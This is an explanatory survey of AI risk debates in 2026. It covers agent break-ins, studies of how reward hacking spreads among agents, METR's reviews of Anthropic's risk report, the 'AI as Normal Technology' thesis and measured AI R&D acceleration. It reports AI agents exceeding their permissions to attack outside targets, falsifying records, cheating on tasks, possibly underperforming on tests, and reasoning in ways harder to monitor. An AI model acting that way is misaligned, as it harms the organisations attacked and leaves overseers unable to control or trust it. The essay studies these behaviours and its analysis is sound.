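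Claude has also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error left it connected to the real internet. This resembles distributional shift, since behaviour acceptable in a simulation did harm outside one. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

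OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack with a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. GPT-6 Astra, released less than two months after the attack, did so in 0% of cases.

That is a large improvement, but it is OpenAI's own result on a test modelled on a failure it already knew about. A test with no breaches also doesn't prove that a model never oversteps, since a model that oversteps 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a breach. In another of OpenAI's tests, on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra's failure rate was 2.4%, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

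Even very low rates of cheating may be too high when companies run agents in large groups. A rate of 0.8% among 20,000 agents would mean 160 cheats, and a single agent started the message board that the attackers used. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

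The cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. A company that tests agents one at a time would miss this behavior.

### Four questions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

Gray Swan's tracker sorts its tests into general risks, such as bias, and catastrophic risks, such as "loss of control". It puts cheating on ordinary tasks under loss of control. An agent that deletes a colleague's file is a present nuisance, but Gray Swan counts it as evidence about a danger many people consider remote.

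Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already argued that the usual division between near-term and long-term problems mixes together several questions. They proposed asking separately how advanced the AI is, when its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. Each question has a range of answers, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others.

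| Case | How advanced is the AI? | When do the effects occur? | How certain are they? | How extreme could they be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Simple | From 2013, with lasting effects on families | Well documented | Ruinous for thousands of families |
| Chatbots and people in distress | Current | Now | Courts have yet to decide what caused the deaths | Fatal for individuals |
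| Hugging Face break-in | Current, in large numbers | Now | Well documented | Serious for one company, and worse if the target were a hospital |
| Permanent loss of control over AI | Probably beyond today's | Unknown, perhaps within a decade | Disputed | Fatal for everyone |

The break-in doesn't fit either of the usual categories. It has already happened, but it involved machines coordinating against the wishes of the people in charge of them. "Long-term" is also a strange name for the last row, since Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk covers only the next ten years. Conversely, a simple model that pushes a family into bankruptcy can affect the children for the rest of their lives.

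Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of how the two labels lead people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts said it wouldn't arrive soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

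Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity as reasons people choose a problem. Some researchers prefer to work on harms they can document, others on whatever could do the most damage. The distraction argument set these two groups against each other. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss, described "two seemingly separate communities" and wanted to connect them.

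There is now more common ground than there was then. People who care only about documented harm have good reason to want agents that stay within their permissions, because Hugging Face and the Australian government have already been victims. People who worry only about extinction want the same thing, so the two groups can share tests, incident-reporting rules and a good deal of technical research.

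But the common ground covers only some present problems. Keeping agents within their permissions would not help a person if an official had lawfully authorised a machine to investigate them because of their nationality. A funder who supported only work that both groups wanted would still neglect the Dutch parents. Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions make this choice easier to see, but they provide no method for making it.

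### Do future dangers show up early?

One might conclude from the history since 2016 that work on present systems is enough, because any serious danger will first appear in a mild form. Reward hacking was an amusing problem in a boat race ten years before it led to a break-in. Within two months of the break-in, OpenAI had built a test for the behaviour and released a model that passed it. Today's cheating may also be a warning of something worse. InternetUA reports an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

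The same history shows that warnings alone do not prevent failures. The companies had known about reward hacking for a decade, and some of the people who later helped lead them had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. OpenAI still built the relevant test only after its agents had attacked somebody. Learning from failure in this way works as long as people can recover from the first serious failure.

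Early warnings are also useful only if people can see them. The boat couldn't hide what it was doing, but the agents in July were already trying to falsify their records. Astra scored best for staying within bounds, but OpenAI reports that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that Astra still struggles to conceal its reasoning on complex tasks.

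Amodei and colleagues anticipated this. They suggested leaving deliberate weaknesses in a system as trip wires, so that an agent would reveal itself by exploiting them. But they warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wires, avoid them, and do something less obvious instead. A test that catches today's models could therefore stop working just when the danger becomes serious, and a model's passing it would look like evidence of safety.

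The opposite conclusion is that some dangers will appear only in more capable systems. The best evidence for it is METR's explanation of why current models are safe. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

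Similarly, a toddler who can't open the medicine cupboard is safe from the medicine without having learned to avoid it. The parents need to fit a lock before the child can reach the handle. If METR is right, each new model weakens the main reason for thinking the risk is low, even if it behaves as well as the last one.

METR's judgement is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and gave Anthropic the right to veto it. "Limited" presumably refers to what a model would need to cause a catastrophe despite people's efforts to stop it. It can't mean weak in general, since models of the same period were doing research-level mathematics. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

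An argument based on limited capability needs reliable measurements of capability, and these are getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that this is true of the abilities that matter for automating AI research. Earlier that month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

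Cheating adds to the difficulty. In Kouremetis's study, it inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test and so look safer than it is. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that capabilities, or a model's tendency to misuse them, will change suddenly as models get bigger.

None of this justifies returning to the speculation that Amodei and colleagues complained about. The claim that some dangers appear only later is true of almost any technology, and by itself it doesn't tell researchers what to do. It becomes useful when someone identifies an ability that AI systems lack, and whose absence keeps people safe, and then tests for it. Vaid showed another way to look ahead by using existing models to produce behaviour that emerges only in groups. Even these methods will miss some dangers, which is one argument for making society more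 resilient in general.

Work on present problems can reveal many future ones, but it can't show that there are no others. It also can't replace safeguards that have to be ready before anyone has seen the failure they are meant to stop. Anthropic's argument from August holds only for models that lack certain abilities, so somebody has to check for those abilities again before each release.

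## Effects without an AGI threshold: "AI as Normal Technology"

Testing every new model for dangerous abilities is most urgent if a new ability can change the world soon after a company builds it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that large changes to the economy and society take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that institutions will shape its effects as they did those of earlier inventions. The term includes technologies with large effects, such as electricity and the internet.

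### From invention to diffusion

A new AI method has no effect on the economy until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think each step has its own speed limit. The examples below extend one from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

| Step | Example from law | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A company trains a better language model | Computing power, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
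| Innovation | Another company uses the model to build a legal research tool | The need to test it in real conditions, where mistakes are expensive |
| Adoption | Lawyers start using the tool | The time people need to learn what it is good for |
| Diffusion | Law firms reorganise their work around it | Business models, professional rules and laws |

The best example in "AI as Normal Technology" of a limit on innovation is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. It could learn that quickly because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. But that loop took more than two decades, because every round put people at risk.

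The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts very rapid progress, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars may have taken decades only because today's AI needs so much data, and future systems may need less. This is a fair objection to treating two decades as a fixed minimum, but it applies less well to diffusion, because even a perfect driving program would need permits, insurance and a fleet of cars.

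Electricity is the most familiar example of slow diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades after its introduction. Factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors.

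### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor applied this reasoning to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects on the war. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of arrival nor immediate effects. If a company declared that it had built AGI, businesses wouldn't know from the announcement how to plan, governments what to regulate, or safety teams what to fix.

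"AI as Normal Technology" argues that OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world more than it describes a machine. An AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job, for instance, unless society allows it to run experiments on patients. No laboratory test could settle whether a system meets such a definition, so people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

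Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect the first country to build AGI to dominate the rest. In 2025 Chinese companies were at most a year behind American ones in model quality, but China was significantly further behind in cloud computing and workforce training. Narayanan and Kapoor think advantages like these matter more, because knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly and the ability to use them well doesn't. They give the example of steam power, which was invented in the Roman Empire but didn't lead to an industrial revolution there.

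The events of September 2026 fit the argument of "AI as Normal Technology" quite well. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia announced that AGI was here or nearly here, but the announcements themselves gave no regulator or customer a new reason to act. A declaration could have had large consequences under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, but only because the two companies had agreed to them in advance.

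The argument is weaker as a claim that no threshold matters, because gradual change can still cross an important one, as when a rising river tops a levee. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, conceding that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could be possible and might have some sudden effects. They want early warning of it, but say that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse.

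### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people who fear AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system solves the tasks it gets, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. An AI might know how to empty a bank account, but it can't do so without access to the account. They argue that people can therefore keep a very capable system weak, and that businesses have strong reasons to do so because mistakes by unsupervised systems are expensive.

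This distinction is useful, but the agent break-ins of 2026 show its limits. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, but hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. A sufficiently capable system can sometimes take power that nobody gave it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that controlling AI without first giving it the right values "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That now looks too optimistic, although better isolation might have prevented the attack.

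Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, partly because there is no single scale of intelligence on which to compare species. The AI Futures Project responds with a 2017 parody that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether you measure length, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure. Similarly, a machine could be so much better than people at so many things that it wouldn't matter how the scores were combined.

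This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't address the argument about power, since a jumbo jet also needs fuel, a runway and permission to take off.

### Would automated AI research escape the limits?

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow progress. They define this as when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate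 all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The group accepts that factories and some other industries will be slow to adopt AI. But it thinks the speed of adoption depends on the boldest users, and that the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face hardly any of the usual barriers to diffusion, because they have few regulations to satisfy, their staff are experts, and they can use a new model the day it is ready. If their use of AI produced a superintelligence, the group argues, the companies could then use it to overcome the barriers elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to remove bureaucratic requirements.

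Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most about that last step. They also doubt that AI research can speed itself up without limit, but they say their case doesn't depend on that doubt. They expect product development and diffusion to move at human speed even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, because many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it and can't be removed by improving its design. They complain that the forecasters mistake self-improvement for the main disagreement.

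Evidence from AI laboratories can show whether AI research is getting faster, but not whether a much more capable system could get past a drug regulator or a planning committee. Surveys of ordinary businesses show how slowly firms adopt current AI, which the forecasters largely accept, but they provide little evidence about a system that could design its own products and train its own users.

Some limits would survive almost any improvement in AI. For example, a more intelligent designer can't speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. But a government or an army that wanted to use a powerful system wouldn't have to wait for dentists and law firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about business incentives is less reassuring there, because armies are under pressure from enemies rather than customers. Their case for slow effects is therefore stronger for the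 economy as a whole than for the few organisations that the forecasters worry about.

### Adoption and profits in 2026

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

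These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far. Most businesses haven't adopted a technology that can write software and prove theorems, and most companies in McKinsey's survey can't see an effect on their profits. But slow early effects don't show how large the later ones will be, since electricity's effects were slow at first too.

AI use also varies widely between industries, which the averages don't show. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, according to the same Census figures. This fits the criticism that the normal-technology thesis may hold only for slow sectors. In software, mistakes are often easy to find and undo, and no patient's health is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their framework predicts such differences, because the limits they describe are tightest where errors do most harm. That is true, but it also means "decades" is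 a poor forecast for any particular industry.

The two sides disagree even about how quickly people have adopted AI so far. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. A doctor who had used ChatGPT just once, to check a drug's side effects, might count towards the higher figure but not the lower one.

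Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but many won't use it. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan also cites an older American survey in which 40% of adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

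Hours of use are an imperfect measure too. The AI Futures Project points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has changed how people shop. An official could spend five minutes getting a trade policy from a chatbot, and the consequences could last for years.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI companies are a hard test for the claim that bottlenecks always remain, since they have the fewest barriers to using their own models. Anthropic's Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human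 supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

More code doesn't mean proportionally faster research. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 45 times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/45), or about 1.96 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would go only twice as fast unless something also sped up the other half.

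METR, an evaluation group, spent 11 weeks investigating how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It estimated that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. The estimated speed-up varied a great deal with how METR analysed the benchmarks.

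| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Speed-up due to AI, if it accounts for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result | 1.1 times | 1.08 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times | 1.31 times |
| Main estimate | 2 times | 1.74 times |
| Highest result | 2.9 times | 2.34 times |

The last column splits each speed-up into factors that multiply. In the main estimate, AI makes progress 1.74 times as fast, everything else makes it 1.15 times as fast, and together they double the pace. Lifland and colleagues similarly put AI's contribution at 1.7 times. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, which makes sense because research also depends on inputs such as computing power, which more productive employees don't supply.

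METR's report was the largest single influence on their new forecast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. If the true contribution were nearer 1.3, the surprise would probably be much smaller. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check, though METR was still free to publish its main conclusions.

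Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but did not significantly speed up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

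These statements may be compatible. If progress gets harder as models improve, a lab might need more and more help from AI to maintain the same pace. The situation may also have changed within weeks, or the two statements may be based on different standards. In any case, DeepMind's report is good evidence that a lab can automate most of its coding without a dramatic acceleration in progress.

The forecasters' own record is another reason for caution. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its prediction for the full automation of coding three to five years later. Three months after that, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the group expected superhuman researchers in 2027. Forecasters should revise their predictions when they get new evidence, but the group's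 simpler methods still gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made some modelling errors.

### Research without a clear target

Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a program run faster. The famous mathematical results of 2026 also had a clear measure, since a computer could check the proofs. Choosing a research question and deciding what would answer it are harder to score.

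Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this as part of a project called CRUX. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made them public. They gave an agent each team's research question, six days, $3,000 of access to a language model and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

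The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had been too pessimistic on this point, expecting the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The agents' judgement was much worse. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

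Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also had a position to defend, although they published the reviews and most of the records. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which several models have since overtaken. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but it is no longer the best model either.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. However, two Claude models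 matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Epoch's result is similar to CRUX's, even though Epoch used newer models and different work. This suggests that weak research judgement wasn't just a defect of one model. However, an average of 82% isn't far below the standard, and a company can get a lot of help from an assistant it wouldn't hire as an employee.

The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) point to the same gap. Optimists and sceptics alike often expected coming up with research ideas to be harder for AI than carrying them out. Two interviewees thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

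How much this slows AI progress depends on how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most improvements come from trying thousands of variations and keeping whatever scores best, agents with poor judgement could still speed up progress enormously. If progress depends on occasional new ideas, it will soon be limited by how quickly people can supply them. METR's result and the CRUX result can both be right, because METR mostly measured tasks with clear answers and CRUX avoided such tasks.

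The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which experts forecast whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two, triple the earlier pace. They gave this an 18% chance in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. By comparison, METR estimated a doubling of the pace at one company.

### Attackers don't wait for diffusion

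A law firm has to retrain its staff before it gets much out of AI, but a criminal with a laptop doesn't. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the labour market but thought AI's risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products.

They replied in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agree that an attacker can skip slow organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

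"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. To enforce nonproliferation, governments would have to control which models anyone may publish or use, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still make those controls ineffective.

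Narayanan and Kapoor's model for resilience is computer security. Companies responded to the spread of malicious programs across the internet by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and fixing faults faster, and governments didn't ban computers. Defenders also used the same automated flaw-finding tools as attackers. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

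These resilience measures are sensible, but they have to diffuse too. Thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies would need to install defences, train staff and find the money, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory predicts that this will be slow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that institutions may not speed up along with AI research, so faster progress could leave them even less prepared. Attackers would then be using new models as soon as they were released, while defenders were still waiting for funding.

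Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American governments are bad at this kind of patient policymaking. They also accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help for a short time, if defenders use the time to prepare. A few months could be very valuable to a hospital, but only if it has a plan.

Chatbots used by people in distress expose another gap. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without any institution having to adopt it or any business having to reorganise, so a lonely teenager could confide in it without waiting for either. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the harmful effects of chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. They see such surprises as a reason for flexible institutions, but institutions have very little time to respond before people are using this kind of product.

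### Institutions as the limit on speed

By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting more emphasis on how much change AI might bring. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call advanced AI a "transformative general-purpose technology", but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress does. They want serious reform of institutions and a range of defences against AI risks, with resilience at the centre.

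This is less of a reversal than it may sound, since they had compared AI with electricity from the start. The biggest change is in what they plan to study. They now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it one of their four lines of research. They also intend to repeat the CRUX experiments with better models, which should show them early on if agents start producing research that experts accept. That would weaken an important part of their case against rapid self-improvement.

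Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as problems to solve. Suppose a new medicine takes two years to discover and eight to test. AI that made discovery instantaneous would save only two years. They want to ask whether researchers could safely do some of the testing by computer simulation and how regulators might have to change. But a reform that removes a bottleneck also removes some of the delay that, on their account, gives society time to adapt. They would have to decide case by case which delays protect people and which merely hold up useful treatments.

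Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, objects to the thesis from the opposite side to the forecasters. She argues that the word "normal" invites people to accept AI. A school that thinks of chatbots as the next electricity may ask how to introduce them well without ever asking whether it wants them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but they doubted it would convey their disagreement with people who see AI as exceptional. They also expect AI to bring the harms of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and their previous project exposed AI products that didn't work or that hurt people. Still, the objection has some force against their recent writing, which gives resistance to self-driving cars as an example of obstructing progress. But their theory doesn't require anyone to welcome AI. If institutions control how fast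 it spreads, a school or a city can also decide to keep it out.
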